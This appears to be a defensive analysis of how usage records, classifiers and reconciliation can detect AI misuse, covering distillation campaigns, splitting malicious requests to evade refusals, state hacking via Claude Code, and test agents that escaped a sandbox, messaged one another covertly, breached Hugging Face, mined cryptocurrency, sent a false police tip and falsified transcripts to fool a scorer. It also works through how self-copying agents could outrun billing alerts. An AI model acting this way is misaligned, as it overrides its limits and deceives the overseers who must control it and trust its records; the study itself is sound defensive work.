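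Anthropic doesn't say which signal came first in each case, or how long the accounts had been running. It does say it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which counts as early warning here. The Alibaba case is less encouraging, because Anthropic knew enough to write to senators in June, yet the exchanges it counted continued through the end of July.

Detection has become faster since then. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began. At 860 exchanges a day, an account makes about 70 in two hours. A campaign that lost every account after two hours would need 42,000 new accounts a day to keep up 3 million daily exchanges. Accounts can work faster than that average, so the real number would be lower, but a quick ban clearly makes a campaign harder to sustain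 in a way that a monthly review can't.

When a campaign is large, a smaller share of alarms is also false. According to 许, the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier is below 0.1 percent. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts and catches 90 percent of campaign accounts, and that 5,000 of a million accounts belong to a campaign. It would flag 4,500 campaign accounts and 995 honest ones, so 82 percent of its alarms would be correct. If only 100 of the million accounts were harmful, 8 percent would be correct. If the rate applies to requests instead of accounts, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests could have up to ten wrongly blocked.

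Anthropic's biggest reported success against distillation came mostly from making Claude's answers less useful to copy. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning and block attempts to extract it. One of them uses the account's creation date. On certain models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which is a common trick for extracting the reasoning. Because this rule applies to every new account, it works without waiting for a campaign to be detected.

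The company also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A customer whose key is stolen eventually complains, but a distiller who pays is a source of revenue, so the provider earns more if it doesn't look for distillation.

### What other companies saw

Google and OpenAI also reported distillation attacks in February 2026. Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. That attack was much smaller than Alibaba's campaign, which made as many exchanges in under an hour at its peak. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around access restrictions on OpenAI's models and systematically collected the models' answers.

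A campaign can divide its work so that each provider sees only part of it. Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers on cybersecurity tasks from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so neither company's usage records would contain the whole operation. The US agencies describe campaigns that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so a block that looks successful to one company may have moved the traffic to another.

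Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators (identifying details of suspicious activity) with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors helped it work out who was behind a campaign. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them. This should help most with linking accounts, since a card or address that looks harmless in one company's records may already be tied to a known case in another's. But the people running a campaign can change cards and addresses, so the indicators lose value if companies take weeks to exchange them.

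### The dispute over who did it and why

The accusations have mattered politically from early on. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies' September advisory named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

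Others question Anthropic's motive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic, meant to stop others from advancing the way the leader did. Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

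Distillation is a normal technique, as the ministry says, and Anthropic accepts this. Its complaint is about fake accounts, stolen cards and a breach of its terms. The point about motive is fairer, since Anthropic competes with these companies and used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the logs outsiders would need to check its figures. The American advisory supports the main accusations, but the US government is also competing with China.

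The evidence that the accounts worked together is probably stronger than the evidence about who was behind each request. Shared payment cards and synchronised timing are hard to explain by chance. But some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account in those pools may have worked for any of the three. To arrive at separate totals of 151 million, 23 million and 12 million exchanges, Anthropic had to decide which company each request came from, and payment and network records from a shared proxy can't show that.

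## Can they reveal harmful use that looks ordinary in volume?

Some harmful projects need no more text than an ordinary job, unlike a distillation campaign, which needs so many answers that its total is large however many accounts share the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. In the usage records, this work probably looked like any other large software project.

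Propaganda can take very few tokens to produce. Someone in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, worded to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary citizens. Fifty short posts come to perhaps 3,000 tokens, which is less than a coding agent may send in its first request. The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops, so a token count could not distinguish the propaganda from the advertising.

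### What first gave the operations away

AI companies publish accounts of operations they have shut down, and sometimes mention what first drew their attention. The table covers twelve operations from the September 2026 report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

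| Operation | First lead | Kind of lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored intrusions, about 30 targets | The "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection | Possibly a usage pattern | Anthropic |
| Data theft and extortion, at least 17 organisations | Analysts hunting for threats | Investigation, trigger not given | Anthropic |
| Nine-month intrusion campaign in Vietnam | Analysts hunting for threats | Investigation, trigger not given | Anthropic |
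| North Koreans in remote technology jobs under false identities | Press and public reports, then intelligence from partners | Outside information | Anthropic |
| North Korean group that spreads malware | Automatic ban before the first prompt | Account details | Anthropic |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, a tool that summarises conversations | Content | Anthropic |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | Outside information | Anthropic |
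| Kenyan political posts | Tip from OpenAI | Outside information | Anthropic |
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | A classifier blocked a request | Content | Anthropic |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | Investigation, trigger not given | Anthropic |
| Fake dating apps | Not stated | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | Not stated | Unknown | OpenAI |

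Three of these twelve cases started with outside information and two with the content of conversations. One may have started with a usage pattern, though Anthropic doesn't say what kind of detector flagged it. In five, the company either doesn't say how it found the misuse or credits an investigation without explaining what prompted it. Microsoft's case over stolen Azure keys, described earlier, also started with content.

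The September 2026 report is even less informative as a whole. It has 36 case studies, excluding those on distillation. Anthropic names a specific first lead in three, which are the two tips and the blocked request in the table. It credits eleven more to internal detections or investigations and gives no clear lead for the remaining 22. In two of those 22, both about toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for getting around its regional restrictions, so location data may have played a part.

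These counts probably understate how much account and usage data contribute. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, so it probably left out routine ones such as an automatic ban for using a known bad address. Most of the accounts behind the dating apps came from proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Companies also have a reason not to tell criminals how they were detected.

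The North Korean malware group is the only one of the twelve that Anthropic clearly stopped before it used the model. The group created four accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of them before they sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic probably recognised the group by its network addresses and domains, which security researchers had already linked to it, and might have missed a group using new ones.

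### An attack at several requests a second

The best evidence that tempo can reveal an attack is the intrusion campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, had written a program that ran Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies, and they broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

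At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic had first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure a day later. The correction matters for detection because thousands of requests a second would stand out on almost any account, while several might not. For example, a peak of 5,000 requests at two a second would last about 42 minutes and equal the total from 25 ordinary coding-agent runs of 200 calls each. In 2024, Sysdig monitored stolen AWS credentials that were used to make nearly six requests a second for three hours.

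Anthropic calls the request rate physically impossible, which is true for a person at a keyboard, so the rate is good evidence that a program sent the requests. But programs send a large share of all requests to AI models, and few of those programs are used for attacks.

Anthropic also points to a large gap between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, which it takes as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of explaining things to a human reader. A provider could look for the same gap in other accounts' usage records, but any agent that resends its history has one. In the earlier example, a normal session of 50 turns used nearly 3 million input tokens and can't have produced more than 100,000 output tokens, a ratio of about 30 to one for harmless work. Counting only uncached input would be fairer, but an agent that reads stolen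 databases would still look much like one that reads contracts for a law firm.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we don't know how long it took to detect, but the attackers had time to launch it before they were noticed. Anthropic then took ten days to work out the campaign's full extent, banning accounts as it found them, and an attacker who can break into a network in an afternoon can do a lot in that time.

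### The dating apps

A Chinese app studio kept up a similar pace for two weeks, though no single exchange looked harmful. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over those two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't, and mixed these people into the same feed at a ratio of about one to three. Users could send a limited number of messages before they had to buy more.

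Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of almost two a second. That is at most 36 a day per persona and about seven per person on the other end. A legitimate companion app, where users know they are talking to a machine, could easily produce the same figures.

Reading the conversations one at a time would have helped little. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed the payments or the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these exchanges were with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

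The operation looks suspicious when its parts are considered together. The studio spread its traffic over many throwaway accounts but sent it through a proxy server in the United States. A provider that grouped accounts by network address could have noticed that one customer was using many of them. The studio's software work would then have shown why, since its developer documentation described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the operation this way. The studio also sent requests through other people's proxy networks, which would have made its accounts harder to link.

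### Small amounts of dangerous text

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic looked further partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The platform normally hid their requests behind a zero-data-retention service.

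No usage alarm would have flagged that request, but account details helped Anthropic investigate once it had a lead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

In another case, someone had Claude draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller who served more than a dozen customers, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. It had a randomly generated email address and shared proxies with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account did look suspicious, but because of the reselling. The hour of virus research was a small part of its traffic, and nothing in the billing data would have distinguished it from the rest.

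A third researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its better models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. A usage record would show this preference for weaker models, but it would show the same pattern for customers trying to save money.

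Influence operations can be nearly as small. Anthropic identified a single operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news for a political party's rural supporters. The operator's program asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions in each batch, so the known output of about 1,500 headlines took about 100 batches, or three or four per account. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a small network of accounts that wrote posts about the South China Sea, Hong Kong and American politics.

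A French advertising agency produced much more, at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, but the telling pattern was visible on the public web, without access to usage records. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Some harmful use also leaves only a brief usage record, because the customer gets a tool they can keep using. The accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity on several social networks. Such code can run for months without another call to the model. The Malian surveillance platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further engineering work but not the surveillance.

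### What marked out the most dangerous hackers

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) asked what distinguishes the worst attackers from the rest. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, then gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm.

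The strongest marker was lateral movement, or spreading from one hacked computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Techniques such as extracting stored passwords and planting hidden control programs on web servers were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

Several traits that security analysts usually rely on were poor predictors of risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, which explains about 7 percent of the variation. Whether people used the chat window, the API or Claude Code made no measurable difference, and 80 percent of them used Claude Code. The state-sponsored campaign of 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used.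 It differed from them in using a program that chained the steps together and let Claude carry them out with little human help.

The study doesn't directly test usage records, because none of its markers is a token count, a request rate or a time of day. Chained attacks do leave traces in those records, such as long runs of calls with no pause for anyone to read or type, but legitimate coding agents leave the same traces. The study also can't show how well any marker would separate attackers from harmless customers, because every account in the sample had been banned. Some of the link between lateral movement and risk is probably built into the score, since an attack already under way inside a network counts as more harmful than a plan for one.

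The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude during live attacks. If that continues, the techniques that now distinguish the worst accounts will become common, and monitoring will depend more on recognising how the steps fit together.

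### Dividing the work

A careful attacker tries to prevent anyone from fitting the steps together. In the 2025 campaign, only the attackers' own program contained the whole plan. It gave Claude small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task could have been part of a legitimate security test, and the attackers told Claude that it was.

In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten of an operator's openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable once the operator split the work into innocent-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The operator also used free accounts registered to 16 separate organisations. The weapons engineers in Yemen hid their purpose in a similar way, and Anthropic blocked many but not all of their requests. They test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to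 have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

In principle, a monitor can catch a harmful project divided into many requests by adding up weak evidence. Suppose a typical request from such a project is 1.5 times as likely to come from a harmful account as from a harmless one. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, a single such request barely changes the chance that the account is harmful. But twenty of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raise that chance to 25 percent. If the user divides the twenty requests equally among four accounts that nobody has linked, the chance for each account stays below 0.1 percent.

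Link analysis of the usage records can reconnect the four accounts. The 25 percent figure is far too optimistic, though, because the twenty requests aren't independent evidence. A professional security tester asks many of the same questions as an attacker, one after another. Someone still has to judge the larger body of text that linking the accounts produces.

An operator can also divide the work among companies, as Zhipu did. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for the paid workers, and a third model for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operations that combine several models, including one by a Russian group OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The group also used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

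Switching also makes refusals less effective. In a case OpenAI reported in February 2026, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI could learn this only because the user came back and the company could read the reports.

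### Usage records, content and summaries

Clio, the tool that led Anthropic to the Russian-speaking malware developer, is a compromise between counting tokens and reading conversations. It uses a model to summarise conversations and then groups similar summaries, so analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading their messages.

| | Usage records | Classifiers and human review | Grouped summaries |
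|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to catch | Linked accounts, automation, sudden changes, access from unexpected places | Known dangerous subjects, even in a single request | Types of misuse that nobody had thought to look for |
| Most likely to miss | A harmful project of ordinary size | Work in harmless-looking pieces, and research with both good and bad uses | Rare activity that resembles little else, and harm that happens quickly |
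| Main cost | Little extra data to collect, but many false alarms | Computing for every message, reviewers' time, lost privacy, refusals of honest work | Computing, and some loss of privacy because a model still processes the text |

Summaries can reveal misuse too late to stop it. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for viruses, within two hours of Claude writing the code. A pattern that takes a day to show up in grouped conversations would be too late to prevent that. A classifier, by contrast, can block a request before the model answers it.

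Developers have to decide what a classifier should block, though. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked almost nothing in two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic deliberately designed it this way because its purpose was to keep novices from making known weapons of mass casualties, and the same toxin research can lead to a painkiller or a poison. The classifier also allowed the orthopoxvirus application, whose stated aim was to weaken the virus. A stricter classifier would have stopped these projects along with a great deal of medical research.

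Human review is impractical for cases as large as the dating apps. Reading 2.36 million messages at five seconds each would take about 3,300 hours. The reviewer would also see what people had written in confidence after already being deceived. Usage records avoid that intrusion and are often better evidence of who is behind an account. OpenAI noticed that a group of accounts posing as a Hong Kong consultancy worked mainly during mainland Chinese business hours. Hundreds of millions of people keep those hours, so the pattern was useful evidence only alongside other clues, such as the simplified Chinese characters in the prompts.

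Anthropic has also started from account information and then looked at content. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Starting from account information greatly narrows the search, but it misses anyone who hides where they work and puts honest scientists under suspicion because of their employer. Anthropic concludes that it can offer advanced biological abilities safely only if it can verify who its users are and keep enough data to investigate misuse.

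## Can they reveal an agent that takes computing power or access it was not given?

Checking customers' identities doesn't help when an AI company's own agents go beyond their instructions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had its own logs and several warnings, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in first.

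### The signals before the breach

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and checks whether the agent can use it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents weren't supposed to contact each other or freely access the internet, but all of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They found ways to leave messages for one another on that server and to reach the internet through it.

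The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the account of how the victim found out comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Alert about a scan of the internal network | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test needn't stop |
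| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the package server fail, which set off an alert | Incident responders | They found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
| About 13 July | Suspicious combination of security signals | Hugging Face | It shut the intruders out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual API calls to do with identities and permissions | Incident responders | They stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

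None of these signals came from token counts or bills, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any alarm based on them. The 27 June alert came early enough, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board, but they didn't think it was a reason to stop.

The server failure on 4 July was a volume signal, and OpenAI responded by taking the server offline, removing the agents' credentials and blocking the routes they had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

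The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It went off at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the machines running the test environment. OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

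All three of OpenAI's alerts and most of the attack came at weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its own alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Would token counts have helped?

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 joined the main message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

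Most of the agents that joined had unsolvable tasks. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join as they used more reasoning tokens.

That suggests an easy way to choose which agents to watch, by picking those with unsolved tasks. Suppose OpenAI had spread 30,000 agents evenly over the tasks, and 93 percent of the 1,200 that joined were working on unsolved ones. About one in six agents with an unsolved task would then have joined, compared with one in 280 of the others. With a base rate of one in six, most alarms from even a fairly crude second check would be correct.

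Token use alone would have been a poor alarm. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, so it expected heavy use. Legitimate work can also cost more per day than a theft. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 of API credits in their six days at OpenAI, a daily rate more than twice that of the thief who stole METR's key in March.

A count of requests to the package server would probably have been more useful, because an agent that only needs software has little reason to return after installing it. The main message board alone held about 1.2 million entries. However, many agents shared one credential for the server until early July, which would have made it hard to tell their requests apart.

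OpenAI's preferred remedy is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It now runs automated monitors over the agents' reasoning and actions, and says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. For example, one wrote "We've found other agents!" when it came across the message board.

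Still, OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Staff also need to act on the alert, which they didn't do in June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false, and this new rule might matter more than the monitor.

### Training processors that mined cryptocurrency

An agent can also misuse processors that its developer has already paid for. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an agent model that Alibaba's researchers trained partly by reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems.

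The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs, they found that the odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being asked to, the agent had diverted processors from training to mining and, in one case, had opened a remote connection to an outside computer.

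The paper gives no dates, amounts of money or numbers of processors, so we can't work out how long the mining went unnoticed. The researchers say the mining increased their operating costs, but they were alerted to it by the firewall rather than by the higher costs.

A bill is a weak signal here because a customer who reserves a processor for an hour pays the same whatever the processor computes. The bill rises only if training takes longer. If cryptocurrency mining took 5 percent of the processor time, the job would take about 5 percent longer, and an engineer could easily blame the delay on a slow network or a faulty machine. Measuring training progress per processor-hour would reveal the loss sooner than the final bill would, although it wouldn't reveal the cause.

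### Claude's unauthorised actions on outside systems

Other unauthorised actions use almost no computing power. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
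- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has briefed the White House.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Filling in a short form uses very few tokens, so it would not have set off a usage alarm.

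Anthropic was slow to find a more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and published them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed. In them they found the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

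Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. With harm this rare, even a detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would produce about 480 false alarms.

A network alarm could have been far simpler, because a test environment without internet access should never connect to a public address, and a single connection is enough to justify an alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

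### What a self-copying agent would need

So far, the developer could end each of these cases by switching the agent off. That would no longer work if an agent copied itself to computers outside the developer's control and found a way to pay for them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills an agent would need to do this with a set of tasks called RepliBench, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One task is to open an AWS account, including simulated email and text-message checks. Another is to get past a simple identity check with a generated selfie and a matching photo of a fake ID.

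Other tasks involve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. The agent has to copy a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. It also has to install working copies of itself across a network of machines, and the test checks whether each copy can do the same.

Each thing the agent needs would leave traces with different people.

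| Need | Whose records would show it | What might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's logs of file access and outgoing data | The weights may already be public |
| Processors | The compute provider's account records and the account owner's bill | A large bill, or a victim who owns the machines |
| Money | The payment processor, or the person whose card or credits the agent uses | Cryptocurrency, or income from ordinary-looking work |
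| Accounts | Sign-up records at cloud, email and phone companies | Stolen accounts that have already passed the checks |
| Contact between copies | Network logs | Messages on popular public websites |

Stealing the weights might leave the clearest trace. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and few test environments have a legitimate reason to send out so much data. OpenAI's new security plan includes alarms on the volume of data leaving its research network. Token records would not reveal the theft, because copying the weights doesn't require a call to the model.

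In the July incident, agents used several of these skills against real defences. They found working credentials on the internet and set up a way to send commands to Hugging Face's machines through a public dataset. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator control over several groups of machines. They also used a container that an outside customer had rented on the cloud service Modal as a base for the attack. But OpenAI doesn't report that any agent copied its own weights, and the models kept running on processors that OpenAI could switch off.

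An agent may not need its own copy of its weights, because it could rent a small server for the program that runs it and call its model with a stolen API key. The records would then look like those from the thefts described earlier, and the key's owner or the model provider would have the best chance of noticing. The developer could still cut off the agent by cancelling the key, unless the agent had others.

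### What one copy would cost

Suppose a copy needs a server with eight AI processors, which together can hold a terabyte of weights in memory. Rental prices vary, but at $3 an hour per processor, the server costs $24 an hour, or $17,280 over 30 days. Who pays the bill almost entirely determines how obvious this charge is.

| Whose accounts | Normal amount in 30 days | Effect of one copy |
|---|---|---|
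| The three-person agency with the Bedrock bill | $15 | More than 1,100 times the normal bill |
| The three developers in Mexico | $180 | 96 times the normal bill |
| A company with a moderate cloud bill | $50,000 | 35 percent more |
| A company with a very large cloud bill | $10 million | 0.2 percent more |
| A cloud company with revenue of $100 billion a year | $8.2 billion | 0.0002 percent more |

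A cloud company would never notice one copy in its total revenue. Even 475 copies, using 3,800 processors, would add only a tenth of a percent, so the company would have to look at individual accounts to notice them.

A small victim would notice the bill, but the agent might already have copied itself to another account. If the owner sets an alert at $100, the server's charges reach that amount in about four hours, and AWS's budget data may take another 8 to 12 hours to arrive. If the agent needs six hours to find another account, copy its weights there and start running, each copy could start at least two more before the account's owner received the alert. The number of copies would keep growing even if every owner shut down the server as soon as the alert arrived.

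An alert on the server's creation, which can appear in CloudTrail within minutes, would leave no time for that. Cloud companies also commonly require customers to request a higher quota before renting such large machines, so the request could be the first warning. An agent might avoid both warnings by choosing a customer that already rents hundreds of these machines, where the copy would raise the bill by only a fraction of a percent and nobody would be surprised by one more server.

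### Matching use to approved jobs

An AI company is that kind of large user, so an alarm based on its past spending would probably miss a copy running on its own machines. Reconciliation is more likely to catch it. The company takes the processor-hours its machines recorded, subtracts the hours belonging to approved jobs and known idle time, and investigates the remainder.

Suppose a company has 10,000 processors, which provide 240,000 processor-hours a day. The job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, attributes 228,000 of them to approved jobs. Idle time and repairs account for another 11,000. The remaining 1,000 hours are enough to run five copies of an agent around the clock, each on eight processors, but they are only 0.4 percent of the total and could be mistaken for a rounding error. The company therefore needs to match each machine in each hour to a job, not just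 compare totals.

An AI company can also compare its internal model calls with the usage it approved. If an approved test should use 500 agents with a budget of two million tokens each, it should use at most a billion tokens. A total of 1.2 billion means somebody miscounted, agents exceeded their budgets or another program used the test's access. The company can find out which only if every call is labeled with the run that made it and no two runs share a credential.

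Accounts and permissions are also worth checking this way. In the July incident, this might have given the earliest useful alarm. Agents created two administrator accounts on the package server on 26 June, and responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July. A daily comparison with a list of approved administrators could have exposed both accounts by 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

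On 19 July, agents also created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. Cloud companies normally charge for these, so the bill should eventually have shown a charge that matched no approved request. But the security alert went off that same day, before the cost data would have arrived.

Neither OpenAI's report nor *Let It Flow* describes a routine check of processor-hours or internal tokens against approved jobs. OpenAI plans to add monitoring of identities, networks and the systems that control its machines, more sensors on the machines, and decoys to attract intruders. The ROME researchers matched two sets of records, but only to investigate alerts they already had. Without a routine check, METR took three weeks to notice the theft of its key.

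Reconciliation's main weakness is that it misses misuse inside an approved job. ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors that the scheduler had assigned to training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an approved test, so their processor-hours and tokens could have matched the plan. Computing they used at Hugging Face or on Modal wouldn't have appeared in OpenAI's records of its own processors.

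A more detailed approval would help with some of this. Besides how many processors a job may use, it could specify which services the job may contact, how many requests it should need and whether it may create accounts. The ROME alerts were in effect a check of this kind on network traffic. These details are harder to predict for research, and a list that is too strict would produce false alarms every time somebody changed an experiment.

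### Records that an agent can change

Reconciliation also fails if an agent can edit the records. The agents in the July incident worked hard to falsify their transcripts, mainly because they believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify the agents for cheating. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the ones it noticed were small tests, but it can't rule out having missed larger changes.

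However, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the log accurately recorded a result that was already false when it arrived, but anyone who relied on that log would still be misled. METR adds that the technique didn't hide the steps needed to set it up, and it saw no sign that agents had managed to erase earlier entries by 13 July.

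Usage records could help expose such a forgery. In one transcript, the agent appeared to run a command that should have made the computer wait, but the result came back at once because a different command had run. The servers that run the model record the time of each model call, so the time of the next call would show that there had been no wait. The agents' trick altered only the part of the system that carries out commands, not those servers.

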